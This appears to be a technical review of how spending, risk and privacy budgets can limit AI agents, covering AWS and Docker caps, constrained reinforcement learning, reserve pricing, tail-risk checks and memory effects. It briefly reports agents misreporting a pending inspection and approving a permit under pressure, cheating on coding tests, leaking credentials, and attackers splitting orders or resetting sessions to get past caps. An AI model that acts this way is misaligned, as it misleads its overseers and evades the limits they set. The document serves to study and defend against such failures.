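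According to AWS, a temporal policy's window can be at most 24 hours long, and its history never extends beyond one session. The architecture firm could write its $500 session cap in Dogwood, as long as sessions last less than a day, but not its $2,000 monthly cap. The software that calls the gateway also chooses the session's identifier, so it can restart the count by sending a new one. AWS warns developers not to treat these limits as a security control against a determined caller. A separate feature caps each user's requests, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and connection time across every agent behind the gateway. Its windows last a second or a minute, so it helps against a runaway loop but not against slow overspending.

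Developers can also run Dogwood outside AWS's service, but they have to supply much of the system themselves. AWS released a reference interpreter for trying out the language, but InfoQ reports that it is not meant for production. Anyone who builds on it needs trusted timestamps, durable storage for traces and a way to keep one customer's history from reaching another. AWS has since announced a local engine on its Open Source Blog. NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, partly as a route to temporal policies (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*).

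### Budgets on average cost

A Dogwood budget stops an agent once it reaches the threshold but does not help it plan what to buy before then. Planning under a budget is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains software by rewarding good outcomes. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

A Markov decision process describes a series of choices. At each step t, the agent is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). The state and the action together determine the odds of each possible next state. The constrained version adds a cost c(s_t, a_t) and a budget d. The aim is to find a policy (in this field, the agent's own rule for choosing actions) that

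maximises E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

The sums run over one episode, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. Because the limit applies to that average, one episode's total may be twice the budget if another's is zero. Sometimes the best policy relies on this. If the only purchase worth making costs $1,000 and the budget is $500, the policy with the highest expected reward flips a coin at the start of each episode and makes the purchase half the time.

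There are stricter alternatives. A chance constraint limits how often the total may exceed d. A tail constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5 percent (this average is called the conditional value at risk). A hard constraint requires the total to stay within d in every episode. These four invented purchasing agents all meet an average limit of $500 per session:

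| Spending per session | Average | Sessions over $500 | Average of worst 5% | Worst session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $450 | $450 | 0% | $450 | $450 |
| $300, but $510 in 10% of sessions | $321 | 10% | $510 | $510 |
| $300, but $10,000 in 2% of sessions | $494 | 2% | $4,180 | $10,000 |
| $400, but $90,000 in 0.1% of sessions | $490 | 0.1% | $2,192 | $90,000 |

A chance constraint that allows overruns in at most 1 percent of sessions rules out the second and third agents. Because it ignores the size of an overrun, it accepts the fourth, the one that could bankrupt the firm. A tail constraint of $500 rules out the last three, though the second exceeds it by only $10. Only the first agent meets the hard constraint.

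An average limit is probably fine for office supplies if a per-order cap keeps any single session from going badly wrong. It is a poor choice for irreversible harm. Compliance with an average is also hard to verify, because a firm that reviewed 1,000 sessions of the fourth agent would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no $90,000 session.

### Sauté RL: the remaining budget as part of the state

A hard limit on a total is awkward to train on, because whether the next action is acceptable depends on everything the agent has spent so far. In 2022, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues published a neat solution in *Sauté RL* (the name is short for "safety augmented"). They added the remaining budget, z, to the agent's state:

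z_0 = d, and z_(t+1) = z_t − c(s_t, a_t).

Costs are never negative, so z never rises. If z is at least zero when the episode ends, it was at least zero at every earlier step. Keeping the total cost within d is therefore the same as keeping z_t ≥ 0 at every step. This turns one condition on the whole episode into a series of conditions that the agent can meet one at a time.

The method then changes the reward. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward, and once z is negative it receives a large penalty instead. Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can train the agent from there, since the state now contains everything relevant to the limit. (The published version divides z by the budget, so that it starts at 1, and adjusts for discounting, which gives later costs less weight.)

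On the 3rd of the month in the purchasing example, the remaining session budget fell from $500 to $320, $170 and then $50, so the firm's check refused a $90 order. An agent trained with z in its state could learn to skip the earlier $120 order if the $90 one mattered more. Without z, the agent could not distinguish having $50 left from having $500 left, so it could not learn to act differently in the two cases.

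The guarantee is weaker in practice because it assumes an ideal policy and an infinite penalty. Real training uses a finite penalty and produces an imperfect agent, which also exceeds its budget while learning. The researchers tested the method on simulated control problems, such as swinging up a pendulum, not on language models. A principal who trained an agent this way would still want a check outside the model, but that check would need to refuse fewer calls.

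### Pricing each action against a reserve

Most firms that use language-model agents do not train the models themselves, so two proposals from 2026 track the remaining budget in the software around the model.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance. Before an agent takes an action with side effects, a program outside the model makes a cautious estimate of how much worse the outcome could be than under a harmless substitute. If the estimate fits within the remaining reserve, the program sets that amount aside and runs the action. Otherwise it runs the substitute or passes the request to a person. With a reserve of 100, for instance, an agent could overwrite two supplier records, each with an estimate of 40. The remaining 20 would not cover a third, so the program would write down the proposed change without making it.

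Chen sorts actions into seven classes, and each class has a fixed substitute:

| Class of action | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Reading data | none needed; the action runs free of charge |
| Adding data | none needed; the action runs free of charge |
| Payment up to a fixed cap | none needed; the action runs free of charge |
| Changing data in a way that can be undone | record the change without making it |
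| Deleting data for good | log the proposal |
| Payment above the cap | draft it for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outsider, such as a legal email | pass it to a person |

The program assigns the class from the tool's technical specification, so a model cannot lower the charge for a deletion by describing it as tidying up. The cap on free payments does not depend on the size of the reserve.

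But the reserve does not limit the total of payments below the cap, because they belong to a free class and have no price. Chen cites a companion paper for a proof about splitting within a single budget, but it is hard to see how a result about prices could restrain actions that have no price. A running total like Dogwood's would cover these payments. Reads do have a separate budget.

Chen applied the scheme to database changes, customer refunds and recorded tau-bench runs from retail and airlines. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act ranged from 289 to 6,457, a factor of 22. A principal therefore has to calibrate the reserve for each job. In a live test, three language models proposed changes to a real database, and none caused a loss when the reserve was small. This result is modest because a small reserve blocks most priced actions, whether or not they are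 dangerous. The models also differed in how often they proposed further actions after a refusal, so two models doing the same job may need different reserves.

### Budgets on tail risk

Chen's prices are cautious estimates of loss. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of possible outcomes for each step and concentrates on the worst of them. Its system, TAS, keeps the accumulated cost C_t alongside the user's request and the results so far, much as Sauté RL keeps the remaining budget in the state. The cost of a step is a risk score based partly on fixed rules (for example, whether a call sends private data outside) and partly on a language model's judgment.

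Before a step, TAS samples several outputs that the agent might produce and scores each one. It then takes a weighted average of the highest scores, with the most weight on the worst, and compares this with what remains of the budget B for the whole episode:

tail risk of the next step ≤ B − C_t.

Suppose that 10 units of budget remain and TAS samples ten outcomes, nine with a cost of 1 and one with a cost of 30. The average cost of 3.9 is within the budget, but the step fails the check because the worst two outcomes average 15.5. The same step might have passed earlier in the episode, with 20 units left.

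In tests on Llama 3 70B, attacks placed in the user's prompt succeeded 88 percent of the time with no defence, 44 percent with TAS, and 71 percent with the best alternative. TAS also cut the success rate of attacks that reach the agent indirectly from 46 to 14 percent, and it did not reduce the agent's performance when there was no attack. With Qwen2 72B, TAS cut the indirect rate only from 24 to 17 percent, about as much as a much simpler defence that puts delimiters around text. Both models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

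Even by the better figures, many attacks still succeed, and the method has two likely weak points. First, the budget depends on accurate scores, so an attack that the scorer rates too low uses up very little of it. Second, sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a step has a 1 percent chance of disaster, 20 independent samples will miss it 82 percent of the time (0.99^20), and the estimated tail will look harmless. Taking more samples reduces this problem but makes every step slower and uses more compute.

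### Risk in longer episodes

The case for limits on whole episodes is stronger if risk grows as an episode goes on. Even if every step is equally risky, the chance that something has gone wrong rises with each one. The risk of each step may also rise because the agent drifts from its task, gives in to pressure or builds on an earlier mistake, though there is less evidence for this.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. A language model played a user who pressed the agent to overstep its authority. In one scenario, an agent handles building permits, and the records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. In the first turn, the agent checks the records properly. In the second, the user tells it not to redo the whole review, and it writes that it found no discrepancy that would block the permit. In the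 third, it gives the permit final approval. Each turn made the next easier, and a check on the second turn alone would have found only an inaccurate summary.

On average, the judges rated 47.1 percent of episodes unsafe. The rate was over 60 percent for scenarios that tested instability over many steps and for those that tested drift from the original goal. Since every scenario was built to tempt the agent, these rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The scenarios also differ in more than length, so length may not be the cause of the higher rates.

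These runs lasted at most four turns. To check longer interactions, Jia and colleagues also ran 180 of the scenarios with a maximum of ten. More turns give the user more chances to succeed, so comparing the two sets of runs requires a baseline. If every episode ran to the limit and every turn carried the same independent risk, an unsafe rate of 47 percent over four turns would imply a risk of about 15 percent per turn and an unsafe rate of about 80 percent over ten. Only a rate above about 80 percent would suggest that agents become less safe as an episode goes on. A lower rate would not mean that long episodes are safe, since some agents may resist every attempt while others give in early.

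In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) study a related problem in chat that they call conversational risk accumulation. It occurs when a session as a whole violates a policy, every turn judged alone scores below the alarm threshold, and a score that accounts for the history would exceed its own threshold. For instance, a user might split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, or collect harmless facts about a person until they add up to a profile.

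Their detector tracks three signals over a session: how far the conversation has moved from its stated purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. To test it, they built 1,200 sessions of eight turns each, and paired harmful sessions with harmless ones on the same topics. They fixed the length to remove a shortcut found in CoSafe, an earlier collection. In their comparison, every harmful CoSafe session had three turns and every harmless one had one, so a program that only counted turns could classify them perfectly. But because all the new sessions are the same length, the test cannot show whether longer sessions are more dangerous.

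The researchers then took a detector trained only on synthetic sessions and tested it on 972 three-turn conversations with human-written prompts. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation at random, it ranked the harmful one higher 92 percent of the time. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model, scored 99.7 percent, and Llama Guard 3 scored 70 percent. The harmful conversations came from attack data and the harmless ones from ordinary chats, so some of this accuracy may come from differences in style. Qwen3Guard's result suggests that a specialised running score may be unnecessary when a good safety model can read the whole conversation. But the running score updates after every turn, so it could raise an alarm before a harmful session ends.

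## Limits over a deployment lifetime

Most of the counts described so far reset when a session ends, which would defeat some limits. For example, if the architecture firm lets an agent email at most 50 client documents to outsiders over its whole time in service, a new session or a new month should not restore that allowance.

Enforcing this cap requires more than enforcing a session cap. The firm has to keep the count in durable storage outside the agent, so that it survives crashes, updates and restarts. It has to track all copies of the agent under one identity. It also has to decide how much each effect counts toward the cap. A published floor plan should use less of the allowance than a client's bank details, and an agent in service for years will do many things that differ this much.

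### What products count

Docker's tool for running agents lets developers cap cost, tokens and working time. According to Docker's *Budget*, spending accumulates across every message in a session, and all sub-agents share the same budget. Each new session starts a fresh budget, so the cap is "not a lifetime quota across sessions". With a cap of $0.50 and 20 sessions a day, an agent could spend up to $3,650 a year without exceeding the cap in any session.

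The cap is also approximate within a session. The software checks it only between turns, so a run can exceed it by the cost of the turn in progress. If a model has no listed price, the software displays a warning but doesn't count the model's usage toward the total.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budgets per cycle (one pass through the agent's loop of reasoning and tool use), per task and per day. The cycle limit stops a runaway loop, the task limit caps the work done for one request, and the daily limit catches sustained high use. It includes no budget for periods longer than a day. AWS recommends checking the limits before each call, outside the agent's loop, and suggests Cedar policies for all three. Since Cedar is stateless and AWS's temporal policies only use history from the current session, a developer would apparently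 need another system to keep a daily count across sessions.

These budgets mostly measure the cost of running the agent, which has little to do with the harm it can cause. An agent could leak a client list using a few cents' worth of tokens. AWS also has a payment service that caps agents' purchases, but each cap covers a single payment session with an expiry time.

Payment cards come closer to a lifetime limit. With Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a firm can give each agent its own virtual card and attach the agent's ID to every charge. The HexDocs page *Stripe.Resources.Issuing.Card.SpendingControls.SpendingLimits* lists limits per purchase, per day, week, month or year, and for all time. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, past spending still counts toward the limit when a card is replaced, and a limit on a cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards. The totals can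 lag by up to 30 seconds, a long time for a fast agent, and later tips or fees can push spending over the limit.

| | What it limits | Longest window | What shares one count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | model cost, tokens, working time | one session | all agents in the session |
| AWS cost guidance | cost of running the agent | one day | not specified |
| AWS agent payments | purchases | one payment session | that session |
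| Stripe cards | card purchases | all time | replacement cards, or all of a cardholder's cards |

Even a budget for a single run can fail if the agents don't share a count of what they have spent. Microsoft found this while testing TokenOps, its system for limiting the cost of agent runs. In a run with a $2 budget, a research agent passed material to a summarising agent in a separate process. Each process kept its own counter in memory, so the two agents could spend $4 between them while every check passed. Microsoft moved the count into one ledger that both agents read and update. By default, each process checks a local copy of the total and corrects the ledger just after the call. This is faster than checking the ledger directly, but the copy can briefly be out of date. A strict check against the ledger adds a network round trip to every call.

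### A price for irreversible effects

Purchases come with a price, but most other effects do not. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes charging each effect for the loss that would remain after every available attempt to undo it. A cancelled draft order leaves almost nothing to lose. A firm can return some of the goods from a completed order, while a signed long-term contract may leave it with most of the cost. Because the outcome is uncertain, the charge is a high percentile of the possible remaining losses:

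c(e) = the amount that the remaining loss from effect e will not exceed, with 95 percent probability.

In Mohammadi's simulation, an order loses 25 percent of its value on average and 52 percent at the 95th percentile. The charge is based on the 95th percentile, so a $10,000 order uses $5,200 of the budget. When losses have no common unit, the charge can list separate amounts for money, data and downtime, though the experiments covered only money.

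As in Chen's scheme, a program outside the model identifies the type of each effect. It later compares that type with the receipt. If the program can't classify an effect, it counts it as the possible type that uses the most of the limit. Docker's cost cap, by contrast, treats a model without a price as free.

Each charge counts against several nested ledgers: the agent's, that of the workflow the agent belongs to, and that of the tenant, the customer organisation that owns them all. Each ledger has its own budget B and keeps two totals, one for actions under way (reserved) and one for completed actions (committed). An action goes through these steps:

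1. The agent proposes an action, and the pricing service sets its charge c.
2. The program checks that reserved + committed + c ≤ B in every ledger.
3. If any ledger fails the check, the program refuses the action or passes it to a person. Otherwise, it adds c to the reserved total in all the ledgers.
4. When the action takes effect, the program moves the charge from reserved to committed. If someone cancels the action or successfully undoes it, the program refunds the charge.

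Suppose an agent proposes a $40,000 order, which would draw a charge of $20,800 from each ledger. The agent's ledger has $30,000 left and the workflow's has $90,000, but the tenant's has only $15,000, so the program refuses the order. The program checks the balances and reserves the charge in one indivisible operation, so simultaneous orders cannot overdraw the budget.

Mohammadi's budget is a lifetime limit only if its window, the time before it refills, spans the whole deployment. In the main example, the window is one trading day. When an attacker spread a campaign over three windows, the refills let 72 percent of it through. The same ledger could run for a whole deployment without refilling, but choosing its size would be hard. A single budget of 1.5 times the tolerance for the whole period either shut the fleet down or had no effect.

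### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each with its own rate limit and a cap of $50,000 per order. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 ticks. For most of the day each agent rarely proposes an order. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying attractive to all of them at once, and for 50 ticks each agent is 100 times as likely to propose one. These settings should produce about 24 ordinary orders and 125 during the burst, with a median value of about $15,000.

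Every order complied with the agents' individual limits, but the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget, the fleet never exceeded it. Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance, and an attack that split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to stay within the per-order cap.

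| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of the company's tolerance |
|---|---|
| Individual limits | 2.4 |
| Individual limits, with the splitting attack | 3.9 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses instantly | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker with a 50-tick delay | 2.2 |
| Shared irreversibility budget | 0.48 |

The delayed circuit breaker achieved little because the delay was as long as the burst. By the time it reacted, the agents had placed most of their orders. The shared budget stayed well below the tolerance because it charged 52 cents for each dollar of orders, while the average loss was 25 cents.

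Under the individual limits, the attacker moved the full $1.5 million. With the shared budget, the attacker could move only $459,000, however finely they split the orders, because each order counts against the budget by its value. Also capping each agent at 5 percent of the budget reduced this to $200,000. One rogue workflow could still use up the budget that others needed, cutting their completed work to 48 percent. Limiting each workflow to 60 percent of the budget raised that to 89 percent.

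With 200 agents under individual limits, losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance, and with 1,000 agents they reached 48 times. The multiples rose because Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 while losses grew in proportion to the fleet, with 20 times as many agents producing 20 times the loss. A real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss, but it would have to adjust its limits to the size of the fleet, and it could not detect a problem from individual limits alone.

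### Refused work and wrong prices

With its budget equal to the tolerance, the company completed all its routine orders before the burst but only 14 percent of those during it. Afterwards, even routine orders had to wait for the budget to refill. Letting a human authority approve up to 50 exceptions restored completion of this later work to 93 percent and added $75,000 of exposure, which the system recorded separately. This is a sensible way to handle exceptions if the person actually examines them.

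A larger budget lets through more of the burst but gives weaker protection against excessive losses. When the budget was twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in 33 percent of runs. When every charge was halved, they did so in 32 percent. Charging four times too much was safe, but the fleet completed only 5 percent of the work by value.

When prices were accurate, agents handling a mix of refundable and final orders completed 1.8 times as much by value under the budget as under a cap on the orders' full price. But when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77 percent of runs.

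The problem is harder when the same event triggers a burst and reduces recovery. In another test, such an event cut average recovery from 75 percent to 25 percent. Each dollar of orders then lost 75 cents on average, but the ledger still charged only 52 cents. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs, without any sign of a problem in the ledger. Raising the charges once the burst began helped only if the system reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five ticks, 39 percent of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten ticks was as bad as making no adjustment.

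Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether agents act alike. When different agents encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84 percent of them took the same kind of external action. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that it is unsafe to assume agents err independently.

Mohammadi calls pricing the central open problem. Like a chance constraint, a 95th-percentile charge ignores how bad the worst outcomes are, so an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankrupting the firm could have a charge near zero. The simulation drew its prices from the same distribution as its losses, an advantage no real company has. The timed version of the ledger kept its totals in memory, without crash recovery, so the study did not test whether they survive a restart.

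### How memory changes an agent's risk

Mohammadi's prices depend on what an agent does, not on how long it has been in service. That may be wrong for agents that store notes about past work and retrieve them later. An assistant at a medical practice might save one diabetic patient's records and, months later, include them in a reply to another diabetic patient. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures become more common as ordinary interactions accumulate, without any attacker.

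Counting violations over time would not answer the question. When the researchers ran email agents on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations also piled up for an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves became more numerous and more sensitive. So they kept the test inputs fixed:

1. They replayed the first part of a series of interactions to fill an agent's memory.
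2. They ran 40 fixed test inputs against a read-only copy of that memory, so that the tests could not alter it.
3. They gave the same inputs to the same model with no memory.
4. They repeated this after every further 200 interactions.

A violation counted as memory-induced only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in memory. An automated judge decided which responses were unsafe.

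On two invented sets of about 4,000 interactions each, one set in a medical practice and the other in a university registrar's office, the violation rate rose to between 30 and 50 percent for memory systems that search far back. It stayed mostly between 10 and 20 percent for a system that favours recent exchanges. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, about 5 to 15 percent. The researchers chose test inputs on which at least one memory system had already failed, so these figures don't estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. A random sample of inputs produced lower rates with the same upward trend.

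The paired comparison is good evidence that stored content causes some violations. In a human check of 855 pairs, 177 responses with memory were unsafe, compared with 83 without it. Shuffling past interactions left the upward trend mostly intact, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

The size of the increase is less certain. The human check confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labeled memory-induced, so the true rates may be about half those reported. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these false alarms raise the rates equally at every memory size and cannot create a trend. But the judge wrongly flagged 16.5 percent of safe responses with memory and only 4.5 percent of those without it, so its false alarms may also become more common as memory grows.

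A second experiment avoided this problem by using an automatic search instead of a judge. The researchers put fake credentials in the files of two developer-agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and searched the agents' output for them. They gave the agents 20 tasks, with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated developer conversations in memory. Exposure of credentials rose with memory size in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the exposure. The researchers suggest that a large memory dilutes safety instructions and makes handling credentials seem routine. They varied the amount of material but not its kind, so the results don't distinguish these explanations from a general effect of longer input. Neither experiment followed a deployed agent over months of real use.

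Other work partly supports this. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, more capable Claude models cheated more when they had memory. These tests also covered short periods and mostly one family of models.

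*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) found that better information can keep models from relying on outdated memories. When an authoritative tool contradicted those memories, the smallest of the four models tested followed the memory in 19 percent of cases, and the other three never did. When the models had little other information, all four relied on outdated memories at least 92 percent of the time. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

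If risk does rise with memory, the risk assigned to each action from tests at launch will become too low, and the compounding formula for single actions will understate the lifetime risk because it assumes a constant risk per action. The firm would have to retest the agent with its accumulated memory and adjust the assigned risks. Clearing the memory might make future actions safer, but the count of documents already sent should not change, unlike a risk score that resets or decays.

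### Differential privacy as a lifetime budget

The most developed theory of a lifetime budget comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database while limiting what they reveal about any one person. Software adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would have been almost as likely without that person's data. Formally, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs S,

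P[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how much the answer can reveal, and δ (delta) allows a very small probability of revealing more. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make any answer at most 10.5 percent more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. Each further query adds a little to the total revealed, which never decreases.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two rules for the total. Under basic composition, the parameters add up, so k queries cost kε. The advanced rule allows a small extra failure probability δ and gives

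total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total ε of 100 × 0.1 = 10. With δ set to one in a million, the first term of the advanced rule is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 = 1.05 and the second is 0.1 × √(200 × 13.8) = 5.26, for a total ε of about 6.3. Since ε is an exponent, this is a large improvement, reducing the factor e^ε from about 22,000 to about 550, but the guarantee is still weak.

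| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic rule | Advanced rule (δ = 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

The advanced rule gives a lower total over many queries because the noise rarely produces the worst case every time. Some answers may make it look more likely that a person is in the database and others less likely, so much of the evidence cancels out. The basic rule gives the lower total for fewer than about 35 queries at this setting.

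Both rules assume that the number of queries and the privacy loss from each are fixed in advance. In practice, an analyst uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next, how much of the privacy budget to use on it and when to stop. Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter takes a total budget at the start and halts access before the loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and gives an upper bound on the loss so far. Each can fail with a small, fixed probability.

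Putting the privacy losses of past queries into the advanced composition formula does not give a valid bound when an analyst can keep watching and stop just when the answers happen to have revealed unusually much. The formula covers one stopping point chosen in advance, and an unlucky moment is more likely to occur somewhere along the way than at that one point. Adding up the losses is still valid for both filters and odometers.

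Rogers and colleagues proved that a filter can match the advanced rule up to constants, but that in some settings an odometer must give a looser bound. The gap is small. For a database of a million people, the extra factor is about 1.6 before constants, and it disappears when δ is small enough. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a filter that matches the constants too. This filter allows the 100 queries within a total ε of about 5.8, the same bound that a tighter version of the advanced rule gives when the privacy parameters are fixed in advance.

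More precise privacy accounting is not always safe when an analyst can adapt. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied filters that track the full range of possible privacy losses for each query instead of a single number. For most realistic types of queries, an analyst who chooses how much privacy loss to allow as they go can exceed the intended privacy budget, though the excess is limited in the standard (ε, δ) setting.

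### Where agent risk differs

The privacy results depend on a proven bound on the privacy loss from each query. The amount of noise the software adds is known exactly, so the bound holds for any database and any analyst. Nobody can prove a comparable bound on the chance that an agent misreads an instruction. A principal has to estimate that chance from tests, and the estimate may become inaccurate as the agent's memory, tools or model change.

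Each answer also gets fresh noise, so an earlier answer does not invalidate the next query's bound, whereas agents' failures often share a cause. Evidence about a person can cancel out, but a careful email tomorrow does not recover a file that an agent leaked today. If losses were independent, some saving would still be possible, because the worst outcomes would seldom coincide. But a principal who relied on that saving would be exposed to the kind of shared trigger that broke Mohammadi's budget in 59 percent of runs.

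Adding the risk estimates and capping the total is safer because, like the N × p bound for single actions, the cap holds even if failures are correlated. It also holds when the agent chooses its actions as it goes, as long as each estimate is a true upper bound given everything that has happened before. It is hard to find estimates that remain true upper bounds for years.

A privacy filter also works only if every query passes through it. If an agent could read the same files through a second tool, those reads would not be counted. A privacy budget belongs to the database rather than the analyst, and the architecture firm could copy this feature directly. If the firm attached its allowance of 50 documents to the client files, every agent that sent one, including new copies and later replacements of an agent, would draw on the same allowance.

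## Windows, averages and resets

The architecture firm's allowance of 50 documents would never refill, but most limits do, and the refill rule can matter as much as the number. A cap of "100 a day" can allow either 100 or 200 actions in 20 minutes, depending on how the software counts a day.

### Fixed and rolling windows

Suppose a firm caps an agent at 100 actions a day. With a fixed window, the software resets its count of actions to zero at midnight. With a rolling window, it counts the actions in the previous 24 hours before allowing another. An agent with a backlog tries to take 100 actions just before midnight and 100 more just after.

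| Time | Actions requested | Allowed, fixed window | Allowed, rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:50 to 24:00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 00:00 to 00:10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total in 20 minutes | 200 | 200 | 100 |

Under the rolling rule, the agent cannot act again until 23:50 the next evening, when the first of its earlier actions is 24 hours old. A fixed window can allow twice its cap within a period as long as the window, while a rolling window never allows more than the cap. The purchasing agent's $2,000 monthly budget is a fixed window, so eight $500 sessions, four on each side of midnight at the end of the month, would cost the firm $4,000 in a few minutes.

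A cap of 100 actions a day allows about 3,000 actions in 30 days, whether it resets daily or applies to a rolling 24-hour window. The rolling window only stops actions from clustering around a reset. The agent can still take all 100 in one minute, so a firm that wants them spread out needs a second cap with a shorter window, such as 10 an hour.

Rolling windows also need more storage, because the software has to record the time of every action. A more compact version keeps one counter per hour and adds the counts for the current hour and the 24 before it. This sometimes refuses an action that an exact count would allow, but never the reverse.

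### Fourteen hours of driving in 24

The 11-hour driving cap for US truck drivers sounds like a daily limit, but it restarts whenever a driver completes ten consecutive hours off duty. This schedule is legal:

| Time | Activity | Hours driven |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 06:30 to 09:30 | driving | 3 |
| 09:30 to 10:00 | break | 0 |
| 10:00 to 18:00 | driving | 8 |
| 18:00 to 04:00 | off duty | 0 |
| Day 2, 04:00 to 10:00 | driving | 6 |

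The driver drives for 14 hours between 10:00 on the first day and 10:00 on the second. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2011), which introduced the half-hour break, gives the first day's pattern of three hours, a break and eight more hours as a lawful example. Anyone who drives more than 11 hours in 24 must have taken the ten-hour rest within that period, so 14 hours is the maximum unless the driver splits the rest.

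The rule in force before 2003 had a lower cap of 10 hours but required only 8 hours off. A driver could drive for 10 hours, rest for 8 and drive for 6 more, a total of 16 hours in 24. The 2003 rule raised the cap by one hour but lengthened the required rest by two, which reduced the maximum driving time in a day.

An agent's session budget also restarts on an event, the start of a new session, instead of at a set time. But whoever starts the sessions can renew the budget immediately, while a driver has to spend ten hours off duty first.

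### Limits on an average

Some rules cap an average. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education limits residents, the doctors training in US hospitals, to 80 hours a week averaged over four weeks. That allows 320 hours in total, so a resident may work weeks of 100, 100, 60 and 60 hours. There is no separate weekly maximum, although limits on continuous work (24 hours, plus up to 4 for handovers and teaching) and required days off restrict how much fits into one week.

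If a hospital averages work hours over fixed four-week blocks, the average has the same flaw as the midnight reset. A resident who works 60, 60, 100 and 100 hours in one block and 100, 100, 60 and 60 in the next averages 80 in both, yet works four 100-hour weeks in a row. A limit on the rolling four-week average would rule this out.

In 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added an averaged option to 10 CFR Part 26, its fatigue rule for nuclear plant workers. A plant could drop the rule's minimum number of days off if it held each worker to an average of 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. Workers were still limited to 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. In a six-week period, a worker could work 72 hours a week for four weeks, but would have only 36 hours in total left for the other two. The 72-hour cap keeps any week to at most a third above the 54-hour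 average, a protection that residents lack.

A 100-hour week and a 60-hour week have the same average as two 80-hour weeks. The two schedules are equivalent for staffing, but they are equally safe only if risk rises in proportion to hours. If risk rose with the square of the hours, the uneven schedule would be about 6 percent riskier (100² + 60² = 13,600, compared with 2 × 80² = 12,800). If mistakes became common only after 80 hours, nearly all of them would happen in the 100-hour week.

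### Error cancellation

The same offsetting occurs in constrained reinforcement learning, where researchers call it error cancellation. In a constrained Markov decision process, a policy has to keep its expected cost per episode within a budget d. An algorithm that does not know its environment tries a series of policies, one per episode, and learns from the results. Some of those policies will exceed the budget, and there are two ways to add up the excess. Write v_k for the expected cost of the policy in episode k, minus d. Over K episodes,

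weak regret = v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K

strong regret = max(0, v_1) + max(0, v_2) + … + max(0, v_K).

Suppose the budget is $500 per session, and an algorithm alternates between policies that spend $700 and $300 on average. Its weak regret after 1,000 sessions is zero, because each $200 saving cancels a $200 overrun. Its strong regret is $100,000, because that measure adds up the 500 overruns and ignores the savings.

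*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) studies why popular "primal-dual" algorithms behave like this. These algorithms set a penalty for breaking each limit. When a policy exceeds a limit, the algorithm raises the penalty, and later policies become more cautious. When a policy stays below the limit, the algorithm lowers the penalty, and later policies become less cautious. This cycle can continue indefinitely, with individual policies alternating between exceeding the limit and being too cautious, even as the average of all the policies approaches the best safe one. Earlier proofs for these algorithms covered only weak regret, a gap that Efroni and colleagues pointed out in 2020.

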